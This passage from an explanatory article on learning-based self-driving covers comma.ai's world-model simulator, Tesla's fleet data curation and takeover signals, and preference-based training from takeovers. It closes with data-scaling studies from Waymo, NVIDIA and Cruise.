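Here $q(z \mid o)$ is the distribution of summaries for image $o$, and $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution that is the same for every image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two are. It is zero if the summary contains no information about the image, and it rises with every detail the network keeps. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes this divergence. Details that would reveal a warp do not help to predict a path from unwarped images, so the network lowers its loss by dropping them. The engineers found that without the penalty, $z$ still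 contained information about the warp.

A policy trained on these restricted summaries drove well in simulation and on real roads. Users could at first switch it on as an option, and a later release stopped using lane lines for steering altogether. However, the release notes *openpilot 0.11* (2026) explain that any improvement to the policy risked more cheating, which limited the changes engineers could make.

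Reprojection had other limits. Goff and colleagues point out that it treats the scene as static, as ChauffeurNet's perturbed paths did. Errors in the depth estimates distort the image, and reflections look wrong at night. To limit these flaws, the engineers typically kept the simulated car less than 4 meters from the recorded one.

Four meters leaves a lot of room to vary steering but very little to vary speed. A car that drives 1 meter per second (about 2 miles per hour) slower than the recording is 4 meters behind after four seconds. A policy could not learn in the simulator to speed up from 45 to 65 miles per hour unless the human had done so at the same moment. According to the release notes, policies trained in the simulator did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway.

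### Generating the images instead

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what happens next from recent observations and an action. Comma's version generates the next camera frame from the last few frames and a steering and acceleration command. Because the model generates images instead of stretching recorded ones, the simulated car can move more than 4 meters away from the recorded car.

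The company made the change in two stages. Version 0.10, in 2025, used a world model to calculate the training targets but still took its images from reprojection. Version 0.11 used the world model for both. It came out on March 17, 2026, according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*. The company believes it is the first robotics system shipped to users that was trained entirely in a learned simulation.

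The 0.11 simulator first compresses a wide and a narrow camera view from 196,608 numbers to 16,384. A 2-billion-parameter network then generates each new frame in this compressed form, starting from random noise and removing it in 15 steps. The simulated video has five frames per second and can last up to seven seconds. One graphics processor generates 12.2 frames per second, so the simulation runs at about 2.4 times real speed.

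Cheating should be harder in this simulator because the world model generates every frame, including those on the human's path. With reprojection, a clean image meant that the car was on that path. In the release notes, comma predicts that a policy smaller than its simulator won't cheat, but a world model could still render unusual positions less well than common ones. The remedy for its flaws is straightforward, since comma found that image quality improved with more data and more parameters.

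The world model has its own form of covariate shift. It learns from real frames, but after the first simulated frame it works from images it generated, and small flaws can build up until a long simulation is no longer realistic. The engineers partly guard against this by varying the amount of noise in its training. In 2024 they also argued for training it with reinforcement learning, with a reward for simulations that stay realistic from beginning to end.

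### A target calculated from the future

The policy still needs a target to copy, and a generated scene may have no recorded path nearby. The world model therefore also outputs a plan for where the car should go, which comma trains on human paths. If the model's only input were past frames, this plan would have the same fault as any cloned policy. For a car half a meter too far left, it would continue straight ahead instead of steering back.

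The solution, which Goff and colleagues call future anchoring, is to also give the world model frames from later in the recording. In version 0.11, the model receives two seconds of video from before the simulated stretch and one second from after it. If the later frames show the car in the middle of the lane and the simulated car is half a meter to the left, a plan that fits both has to move half a meter to the right. Goff and colleagues demonstrate this by commanding this displacement and letting the anchored model bring the car back.

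The policy that goes into the car can't have the future as an input. It is a much smaller network that receives only the past two seconds, and its training problem is

$$\min_\theta \sum_t L\big(\hat y_t,\ \pi_\theta(\hat o_{t-10},\dots,\hat o_t)\big),$$

where the frames $\hat o$ and the target $\hat y_t$ come from the world model. This is the behavior cloning loss with both the human's observations and the human's actions replaced. The policy has to work out from the road alone what the world model could work out from knowing where the car ended up.

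Human drivers still determine where the car should end up, and the world model generates the path back. ChauffeurNet used a fitted curve for this, and earlier versions of openpilot used a hand-coded planner. A learned path can take account of how people drive. But anchoring the simulation to later frames of the recording also constrains the rest of the scene. In Goff and colleagues' examples, the simulated car changes lanes or a traffic light turns green because the later frames require it. Other vehicles presumably end up roughly where they did in the recording, whatever the policy does, which limits what the policy can learn about its effect on other drivers.

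During training, a recent copy of the policy drives in the simulator while noise disturbs its steering, its pedals and the delay before the car responds. The delay matters because one policy has to drive hundreds of car models. *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025) notes that this delay differs even between individual cars of the same model.

### Simulator tests and customers' choices

In 2017 comma had no closed-loop tests. Its engineers relied on a unitless validation error and what they noticed while driving, and they generally did not know why openpilot behaved as it did. For version 0.11 they ran two kinds of closed-loop test. In one, they moved the simulated car 1 meter to the left or right and let the policy recover. The policy recovered better the longer it had trained. In the other, they started the car at different speeds on an empty highway and watched which speed it settled on. The new policy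 chose an appropriate speed much more confidently than earlier ones. The release notes present these results as videos and plots, with no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was.

The evidence from the road is which driving mode customers chose. In Experimental mode, the learned policy controls speed as well as steering. The alternative is openpilot's conventional adaptive cruise control, which keeps to a set speed and slows down behind other cars. After the new policy went into the nightly build, an unfinished version for volunteers, on January 19, 2026, users of that build came to prefer Experimental mode. Their preference came from real driving, but volunteers for unfinished software are not typical drivers, and a mode can be popular without being safer. The customers were in effect comparing two ways of driving, and the company used their choices to evaluate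 the policy but not to train it.

It is also unclear how much of openpilot's progress came from its simulators. An engineer at comma wrote in September 2026 that most of the driving improvements had come from finding and fixing blatant bugs.

### The current version and its limits

The latest release, 0.11.2, came out on October 23, 2026. By then the company counted more than 30,000 cars and about 415 million miles driven. Learned speed control is still in Experimental mode, in which users should expect frequent mistakes, according to *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022). The plan in *openpilot 0.10* (2025) is to move it into the standard "Chill" mode in version 1.0. Even the policy trained entirely in the world model has a fallback for the car ahead that uses detections from a separate network.

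Stopped cars are openpilot's most serious known weakness. On September 21, 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary investigation of about 30,000 comma devices after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes killed three people and injured 11, and that NHTSA has confirmed the system was on or engaged in several of them. In the one fatal crash with a public report, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a parked police car. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers.

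So far, these crashes are weak evidence about the training method. The trade report *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (汽车商业评论, 2026) points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car, and that on some car models openpilot only steers while the manufacturer's own cruise control does the braking. IT之家 also notes that comma deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake. Training cannot remove that limit, so the driver has to brake in an emergency.

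## Tesla and customer fleets: choosing clips and learning from takeovers

Tesla also trains its driving software on video from customers' cars. It has far more cars than comma but publishes much less about its methods, so outsiders rely on staff talks, interviews with former employees, and a biography of its chief executive, Elon Musk. The company sells the software as Full Self-Driving (FSD), although owners still have to supervise it.

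In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at the computer vision conference ICCV, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, said the fleet produces 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store. The transcript gives no period for this figure, but Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reports it as daily. That is plausible, since 500 years is about 4.4 million hours and Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page mentions more than 5 million customers, so each car would need to drive for less than an hour a day. At that rate, the fleet would record about a hundred times as much driving in a day as comma's whole training set contains. Most of it is uneventful, so Tesla has to decide which clips to keep.

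### Finding rare clips

Elluswamy listed three ways to find these clips. The simplest is a *trigger*, a rule that makes the car save a clip when a specified event occurs. By 2021 Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running on its fleet, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's report on a talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work. The second is to send the cars a small neural network that looks for one kind of scene. The third is to save the moments when a model's prediction differs from what then happened.

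*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes an early use of the small networks. Tesla's software had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by leaves. Engineers trained a detector on the few examples they had and sent it to the fleet. The cars returned tens of thousands of similar images, which the engineers used to improve the detector.

A search like this usually takes more than one round because, when an event is rare, even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose a scene occurs in 1 of every 100,000 clips, and the detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million clips, it finds 90 of the 100 real cases along with about 10,000 false alarms, so a person or a larger network still has to sort the flagged clips.

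Collecting more rare clips gives them more weight in the average error that behavior cloning minimizes, just as raising the proportion of curves did for DAVE-2. But a one-sided selection can teach the policy the wrong behavior. If every saved clip with a bird on the road shows the driver stopping, the policy may learn to stop for all birds. Elluswamy showed one car waiting for chickens to cross and another backing up to go around geese that stayed where they were. A policy needs examples of both to learn when to wait and when to go around.

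### Copying drivers who did well

For years Tesla's cars chose their path with hand-written rules, such as staying between the lane markings and stopping at red lights. In *Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson describes the project that began to replace these rules. Tesla's engineers trained a "neural network path planner" on video from customers' cars, so that the car would take the path people had taken in similar situations. By early 2023 the engineers had analyzed 10 million frames.

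Dhaval Shroff, who worked on the planner, told Isaacson that the engineers used only data from people who had handled a situation well. Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the videos that met this standard went into training.

In its simplest form, this adds a grade $g_i$ to the behavior cloning problem, equal to 1 if the labelers approved of the driving and 0 if they did not:

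$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\sum_i g_i\, L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Rejecting a clip removes it from the training loss. If a driver passes a cyclist too closely and a labeler rejects the clip, the policy has one fewer example of passing a cyclist, but it does not learn that the pass was bad. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two ways of driving through the same scene, and training with DPO makes the worse one less likely. Tesla's labelers graded recordings of single drives, so they had no second version to compare, and Tesla used their grades only to choose which drives the policy would imitate.

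Grading single clips also takes fairly little labor. Isaacson reports that the planner worked well only after training on at least a million clips, and became very good at about 1.5 million. If grading took 30 seconds a clip, grading 1.5 million clips would take 12,500 hours, or about a year's work for six people. But choosing only clips from skilled drivers does not solve covariate shift and may make it worse, since such drivers rarely need to recover from a bad position.

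This account calls for some caution, because Isaacson relied heavily on the engineers and repeats without comment Shroff's assurance to Musk that a car using the planner would never get into a collision. His numbers are also difficult to reconcile. Ten million frames spread over a million clips would be only ten frames each, so either the data grew quickly in early 2023 or the two figures count different things. The grading is easier to believe, since former employees told Reuters (2026) that labelers in Utah annotate good and bad driving, though they did not explain how Tesla uses these labels in training. Musk had described an automatic version in 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*. He said Tesla would find the best path through an intersection by using the drives in which nobody had intervened.

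### From a planner to a single network

In April 2023 Musk tried the new planner on a 25-minute drive through Palo Alto. He never touched the wheel, but pressed the accelerator a couple of times when the car was too cautious. He showed the software to the public as FSD version 12 in a livestreamed drive that August, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023). Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla introduced the learned system for city driving first and extended it at the end of September 2024.

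By then the design had gone beyond the planner in Isaacson's book, which chose a path and ran alongside at least some rules. Elluswamy describes one large network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next action. It can also output information such as detected objects and road boundaries, which engineers use for debugging.

Elluswamy's main argument for this design is that nobody can write down what people want from a car. A driver approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the best choice depends on the situation. It may be right to use the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle if the road is clear. Elluswamy calls this aligning the car with human preferences, but he means preferences taken from recordings of people driving. He doesn't mention anyone comparing clips in either of his two recent talks.

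### Two talks on data and simulation

Elluswamy gave the second talk in June 2026 at CVPR, another computer vision conference. In Elluswamy (2026), *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he said Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles and the software had driven over 10 billion miles. The Chinese outlet 天天值得买, in *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), reports 10.8 billion miles from his slides, about 4.07 billion of them on city streets.

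These miles are more useful in one respect than ordinary recordings, because they contain the situations that the policy's own errors lead to.

Both talks discuss causal confusion, though not by that name. Elluswamy counts the input in "tokens", which here are small patches of the camera images. According to 天天值得买, he multiplied seven cameras by 36 frames a second, 5 million pixels and 30 seconds on his slide, then divided by 25 pixels per patch. The result is about 1.5 billion tokens, which he rounds to 2 billion. The network has to reduce all of this to a steering value and an acceleration value. With so many inputs, some will match the driver's actions by chance, and he gives the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. He presents the fleet's rare clips as one remedy, but they can only help if they include cases where following the false cue would produce the wrong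 action.

Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest problem, partly because good open-loop results may not carry over to the road. Tesla therefore built a learned simulator, a world model like comma's. Its training data doesn't have to show good driving, because the simulator has to predict the results of any action. A clip that a labeler would reject as a demonstration can still be useful for training it.

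Engineers use the simulator to replay old failures. In one, a Tesla came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. In the replay, a newer version of the software gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also alter a scene, for example by making a vehicle in the next lane cut in.

Tesla has disclosed much less about reinforcement learning. In 2025 Elluswamy said the simulator could be powerful for it, because the car can drive there for a long time while one checks that it hits nothing. In 2026 he said training on the simulated video can "close the reinforcement learning loop". He did not describe the reward, apart from the example of avoiding collisions, or report how much the driving improved. Tesla therefore appears to have the means to go beyond imitation, but his talks don't show how much of the current software's driving comes from reinforcement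 learning.

He also told the CVPR audience that FSD was twice as safe as manual driving in a Tesla. That is poor evidence of how safe the policy is on its own, because a person supervises FSD in customers' cars and decides when to switch it on. Reuters notes that drivers often avoid such systems in complicated traffic.

### A railroad crossing

In August 2026 a Tesla running FSD 14.3.7, then the newest version, approached a railroad crossing at 9 miles per hour. The lights were flashing and the train was sounding its horn. The car slowed but then began to cross as the train arrived, and the driver, the auto journalist Lei Xing, braked. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) based this account on Lei's description and dashcam video. The incident was at least the third of its kind that the news site Electrek had documented that year.

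Former employees told Reuters that Tesla had already started a labeling project on railroad crossings after news reports of FSD failing to stop at them. They said managers often launched projects in response to the news or social media. The August case shows that the project had not fully solved the problem, though failures may still have become rarer. The cause is not clear from the video. The network may have missed the lights, or it may have learned from ordinary crossings that drivers slow down and then continue.

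Two large screens in the Utah office showed the average number of miles between driver interventions. One former employee said the figure went up and down "like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. By the time Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the Utah labeling department had about 300 people, twice as many as six months earlier. Reuters spoke to nine former labelers and a former engineer but did not see the videos they described, and Tesla did not answer its questions.

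### What a takeover can teach

Lei's braking was a *takeover*, the moment when a human driver takes control from the automated system. Takeovers seem like ideal training data because they happen in situations that the policy's own driving led to, as in DAgger, and the driver provides a correction for free. A takeover also resembles a comparison, since the driver has judged that their own driving would be better than what the car was about to do.

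A takeover is a very noisy judgment of the software's driving, however. Musk said in the 2019 interview that each takeover raises the question of whether the driver acted for convenience or because the software was failing. He suggested treating all driver input as error. But a driver may take over to leave the highway for a coffee, and at that time the software could not handle every such choice. Training on this takeover as a correction would teach the policy to leave the highway there.

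A justified takeover may also come too late. If the driver waits until a collision is close and then brakes hard, a policy that copies the recording learns to do the same. Other drivers take over too early, when the car would have managed by itself. The absence of a takeover doesn't always mean the car drove well, either. Labelers regularly saw FSD exceed the speed limit, and drivers who don't mind speeding have no reason to intervene.

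Tesla has not published how it turns takeovers into training targets. Two research projects linked to the Chinese carmaker Changan have published their methods. One builds pairs from the two seconds after a takeover, and the other treats the seconds before a takeover as a negative example.

### TakeAD: pairs from a simulated expert

Academic researchers have little takeover data because companies do not release it. For *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) produced their own in the CARLA simulator. A rule-based program stood in for the human driver and received the exact positions of all road users from the simulator. The cloned policy drove using camera images while the program ran in the background. The program took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. The researchers recorded what the program did and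 what the policy would have done.

Each round of training used this data twice. First, the policy learned to imitate the program's actions, as in DAgger. Then it trained on pairs. The preferred action $y_w$ was the program's, and the rejected action $y_l$ was whichever action the policy currently considered most likely. The policy chose from a fixed list of 4,096 trajectories and from short lists of throttle, brake and steering commands, so every action had a probability. The loss is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy:

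$$L = -\log \sigma\!\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid o) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid o) - \gamma\big) + \log \sigma(-\gamma)$$

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.1. If the policy gives the program's action a probability of 5% and its own most likely action 60%, the loss is about 0.14. The loss falls as the program's action becomes more likely, and it reaches zero when that action is the policy's most likely one. The last term is included so that training stops raising the action's probability once the policy ranks it first.

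They tested the policy on 220 difficult simulated routes. The driving score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for infractions, while the success rate counts only routes completed on time and without infractions.

| Training after cloning | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitating the takeovers | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Pairs only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
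| Imitation, then pairs | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Imitation, then pairs, repeated | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Training on both imitation and pairs raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, or 11 routes, over imitation alone. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes the right action more likely but does not specifically suppress the wrong one. Using both gained fewer than four routes over pairs alone, which could easily be chance, since Codevilla and colleagues found that results vary a lot between training runs. Repeating the whole process added another 5.5 points to the driving score and about 6 percentage points to the success rate, before progress stopped after the fourth round.

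Average open-loop error rose from 0.87 to 0.91 meters, while closed-loop driving improved. The inertia problem remained, so the researchers added a rule to press the throttle for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead.

The takeovers in TakeAD are much less noisy than real ones because a program makes them. It follows the same rules every time, has complete information about the scene and never takes over for reasons unrelated to driving. The researchers also inspected the recordings and discarded those in which the program drove badly. No person chose between the actions in a pair, so TakeAD shows that a pairwise loss can help a driving policy, but not that human comparisons would.

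### "Improving While Deployed": learning from the seconds before

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used takeovers from real cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Whenever a driver or safety tester took control, the car saved the 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments, or about 186 hours. Navigation problems, such as failing to take a right turn on the route, made up 35.8% of the total, problems with lane changes 33.5%, and problems with avoiding obstacles 22.3%.

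Ren and colleagues decided against the obvious way to build pairs from these recordings, which is to prefer the path the car actually took, including the driver's correction, over the model's plan. Their model plans six seconds ahead but makes a new plan ten times a second, so the car follows only roughly the first tenth of a second of each plan, and nobody knows how the rest would have turned out. The recorded path also may not be the better one if the driver reacted late.

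Their method instead treats the recorded path as a negative example whenever a takeover occurs within its six seconds. It works as follows:

1. For each moment, collect alternative paths. Some are copies of the recorded path with the driver's correction moved earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The others are the model's own 32 plans and randomly stretched or shrunken versions of them.
2. Train a second network, the scorer, to rate all these paths in light of the scene.
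3. In the six seconds before a takeover, replace the recorded path with the highest-scoring alternative if its score is higher by more than 0.1. Elsewhere, keep the recording.
4. Train the driving model to imitate the resulting targets.

Let $p(s)$ be the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now. Moving the correction forward by $\Delta$ seconds gives the path

$$\tau_\Delta(s) = p(s+\Delta) - p(\Delta),$$

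where the second term makes the path start at the car's present position. If the driver took over three seconds from now and braked, a shift of 1.5 seconds makes the braking start in 1.5 seconds. At 10 meters per second, that is 15 meters sooner. The shifted path may be a bad one, since the road and the other vehicles stay where they were. Some of the shifted paths left the road, so the scorer also needs the model's plans to choose from.

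The scorer learns in two ways. On normal driving, and on the human driving after a takeover, it learns to pick the alternative closest to what happened. For moments shortly before a takeover, this lesson counts for only a tenth as much, and a second loss lowers the recorded path's score $s^*$ relative to the scores $s_i$ of the $M$ alternatives:

$$L_{\text{neg}} = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,s^* - \tilde s}\right), \qquad \tilde s = \log\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{s_i}\right)$$

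The loss is 0.69 when the recorded path scores the same as this average $\tilde s$, and 0.05 when it scores 3 points lower. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison in which the alternatives, as a group, beat the recorded path. The researchers never have to say which unexecuted plan was better, so that has to be learned from examples of normal driving.

However, every takeover counts as a negative example, even when it was unnecessary. In a "bad" path that starts one second before a takeover, the human drove five of the six seconds. The 0.1 margin limits the harm from these flaws, since it left about two-thirds of the pre-takeover targets unchanged in a sample of the training data.

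Ren and colleagues tested the models in a closed-loop simulator built from takeover recordings that they had kept out of training. These are the success rates over 587 runs:

| Situation | Deployed model | Direct imitation of the recordings | With replaced targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
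| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Copying the recordings directly helped overall, so even noisy takeovers contain useful corrections. Replacing the targets led to success in another 37 runs. In one example, the deployed model braked too gently for a pedestrian and hit them, while the new one braked earlier and harder.

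The researchers also trained a version of the scorer on pairs, with the recorded takeover path as the preferred one. The resulting driving model succeeded in 76.31% of runs, slightly lower than the 77.16% with neither kind of preference loss and well below the 81.39% for the unpaired method on the same cases. This is consistent with TakeAD, whose pairs came from a reliable program and trained the driving policy directly. It suggests that a pairwise loss depends on how well the preferred path is chosen, and that a late human correction is often a poor choice.

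The size of the improvement is less certain. The success rate was 75.25% with one shifted correction per moment, 75.93% with three and 81.48% with five. This uneven pattern suggests that the result depends on the settings or on chance. The other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. Ren and colleagues describe checks for collisions, curbs and invalid plans, but not for whether the car followed its route, although navigation was the most common reason for a takeover. They did not report a road test of the updated model.

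## Does more recorded driving keep helping?

A company with a large fleet can always log more driving, so it needs to know how much another thousand hours would improve the policy. In the NoCrash tests, ten times as much driving around one small simulated town often failed to help, partly because the policy learned to stay stopped once it had stopped. But results from 100 hours on a few streets are weak evidence about thousands of hours from many cities. Researchers at Waymo, NVIDIA and the robotaxi company Cruise have since measured this on their own recordings, and all three groups found that more data keeps improving predictions of what the human driver did, though each improvement takes more data than the last. It is less clear whether the driving also improves.

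### Waymo's scaling law

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the network or the computation spent on training. A common form is

$$L(D) = L_\infty + b\,D^{-c} ,$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of data can get below. Ten times the data multiplies the part above the floor by $10^{-c}$. If $c = 0.4$, about 40% of that part remains, while the floor stays where it was.

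*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, more than ten times comma's training set. Like ChauffeurNet, its networks received only the road map, the traffic lights and the movements of road users, with no camera images. Each network used five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, choosing each small movement from a fixed list.

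The researchers trained 84 networks, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on seven compute budgets. Within a fixed budget, a larger network leaves less computation for training examples, so each budget has a best network size. If $C$ is the compute, $N$ the best number of parameters and $D$ the best number of examples, the fitted relations are

$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}, \qquad L = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty \quad (b<0).$$

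With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to train a network 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as many examples. (Compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so these factors should multiply to 10. They multiply to 12, but the exponents are uncertain by 0.08 and 0.06.) The same relations imply that making full use of ten times as many recordings also requires a network about 27 times as large and nearly 200 times the compute.

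The floor may come from the part of human driving that nobody could predict. Baniodeh and colleagues think it could also come from the limits of their study, such as overlapping training examples and a simplified description of each scene.

To test whether better prediction meant better driving, they briefly retrained the networks to plan for Waymo's car along a given route, then let them drive through 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and some reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the network generated 128 plans, and software picked the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled significantly more or less distance than the human driver had.

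Failures fell as compute rose, following a similar kind of curve to the loss. However, the study adds the three kinds of failure together, so a network could improve its score just by matching the human's pace more closely. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes the result as the first sign that more data and compute can improve real-world performance. That is a reasonable hope, but the tests took place in simulation, and Baniodeh and colleagues caution that the range of compute tested was too narrow to establish a power law for driving.

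Baniodeh and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the many cases in which open-loop scores were misleading, but they point out that earlier studies compared planners of different designs, whereas they changed only the scale of one design. Open-loop error might then be a fair guide for choosing a network's size, even if it is a bad guide for choosing a training method, as it was for ChauffeurNet.

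### Better predictions, uneven driving

NVIDIA's results are less encouraging even within one design. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to turn a camera image into a three-second path, on data sets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours. They left out the car's past positions so that the network could not simply extend them, though it still received the car's speed and acceleration. They measured the distance between the end of the planned path and the end of the human's. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the fitted curve for $h$ hours of driving is

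$$E(h) = 0.543 + 1.358\,h^{-0.396} .$$

On this curve, going from 82 to 819 hours cuts the error by 18%, and going from 819 to 8,192 hours cuts it by 9%. Another tenfold increase, to about 82,000 hours, would cut it by only 4%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving their final result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and improving it by 5% would take 273,000. These figures may be optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller data sets predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192.

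However, the floor of 0.543 is specific to this network. A version with a larger image-processing part needed only about 3,000 hours to match the original's error, which supports Waymo's finding that the network has to grow along with the data.

The researchers then tested the policies on two simulated highways with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then leveled off at about 1 kilometer. A further 32-fold increase in data improved the predictions but not the driving. Enlarging the planning part of the network did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

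One kilometer is very short for lane keeping. NVIDIA's earlier PilotNet, which trained on shifted and rotated images, averaged about 500 kilometers between interventions on real highways. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but Naumann and colleagues partly attribute their result to covariate shift and suggest adding recovery paths to the data. Waymo's networks may have avoided the same plateau because they did not have to process simulated images, and because choosing the most typical of 128 plans discards many individual errors.

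Cruise's study falls between these two. Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *DriveGPT*, trained networks of up to 1.4 billion parameters on as many as 120 million short driving examples from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Their fit has no floor:

$$\log L = 2.663 - 0.102 \log D .$$

Training on ten times as much data lowers this loss by 21%. Huang and colleagues estimate that reducing their best loss by another 10% would take 350 million more examples, about three times the 120 million they had. They call data the bottleneck because, when they trained on all 120 million examples, the loss stopped improving once the network reached roughly 100 million parameters.

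They also checked the planned paths of a 26-million-parameter network for more practical faults. All figures are relative to the smallest data set:

| Training examples | Displacement error | Plans that leave the road | Plans that hit another road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 21 million | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 85 million | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 120 million | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

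More data reduced collisions and road departures much more than it reduced displacement error, the usual measure, which therefore understates the benefit. Most of that benefit came from the first tenfold increase in data. However, the car never followed the plans in this test. A smaller version of the model did drive a real car through dense city traffic, including around two double-parked vehicles, but the paper gives only examples of this and no failure rates.

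Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, found that the plateau in closed-loop driving depends partly on the type of planner. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, they repeatedly doubled the training data for two planners in CARLA, one that produced a single answer and a diffusion planner. The single-answer planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, but the diffusion planner kept gaining at the same rate up to the largest data set. Both were trained with randomly displaced camera positions to teach recovery, so a lack of recovery examples cannot fully explain the first planner's slowdown. A planner that gives one answer may average drivers' different choices, as DAVE-2 would have at a fork, and more recordings of both choices do not prevent this.

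### One mile in three thousand

Adding randomly sampled driving is an inefficient way to teach a policy about unusual situations, because most driving is routine. NVIDIA's data was 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how rare the difficult scenes are while building a public data set at Waymo. They searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs with hand-written rules and a large language model that can interpret images. The rules used automatic labels for objects, roads and movements to find scenes in categories such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. The search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept 30% of what it found, leaving about 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000.

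That is about 2,100 miles of rare scenes, in 11 categories, from more than six million miles of driving. At the same rate, NVIDIA's 400,000 kilometers would include about 80 miles of such scenes. The share depends on what Waymo's rules and reviewers counted as rare, but only a far looser definition would make these scenes common.

Rare scenes also hardly affect the average error that training minimizes. Suppose a policy's error is ten times as large in the rarest 0.03% of driving as elsewhere. Those scenes contribute only about 0.3% of the total error, so halving their error lowers the average by about 0.15%. A policy could therefore become much better at handling furniture on the road without visibly changing its scaling curve. The curve could also improve without the policy getting any better at handling such scenes.

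Developers can get more from their recordings by choosing which scenes to add, as Tesla does when its cars search for particular ones. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that adding rare scenes helps more than adding random ones, according to a summary in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned this choice into a calculation. They sorted clips into groups, for example by city, and used small training runs to estimate how much $n$ clips from group $i$ would improve a score for safety, progress and comfort:

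$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the most that the group can contribute, and $\tau_i$ sets how quickly its benefit runs out. The program adds clips one at a time, each from the group with the largest expected gain from the next clip. This matched the result of training on all the data while using 42% fewer clips. The largest pool held only about 90 hours of driving, so the saving could be quite different for a fleet. The method also assumes that each group's contribution is independent of the others.

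### Faults that more data fixes, and faults it leaves

More varied recordings help most with unfamiliar scenes and imprecise predictions. As Holtz and colleagues enlarged their training set, the diffusion planner learned to move out of the way of an emergency vehicle approaching fast from behind, and its success rate on 220 difficult routes rose from 55% to 73%. Jeon and colleagues examined the internals of cloned policies trained on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes and found that those trained on more data were better at ignoring distant vehicles.

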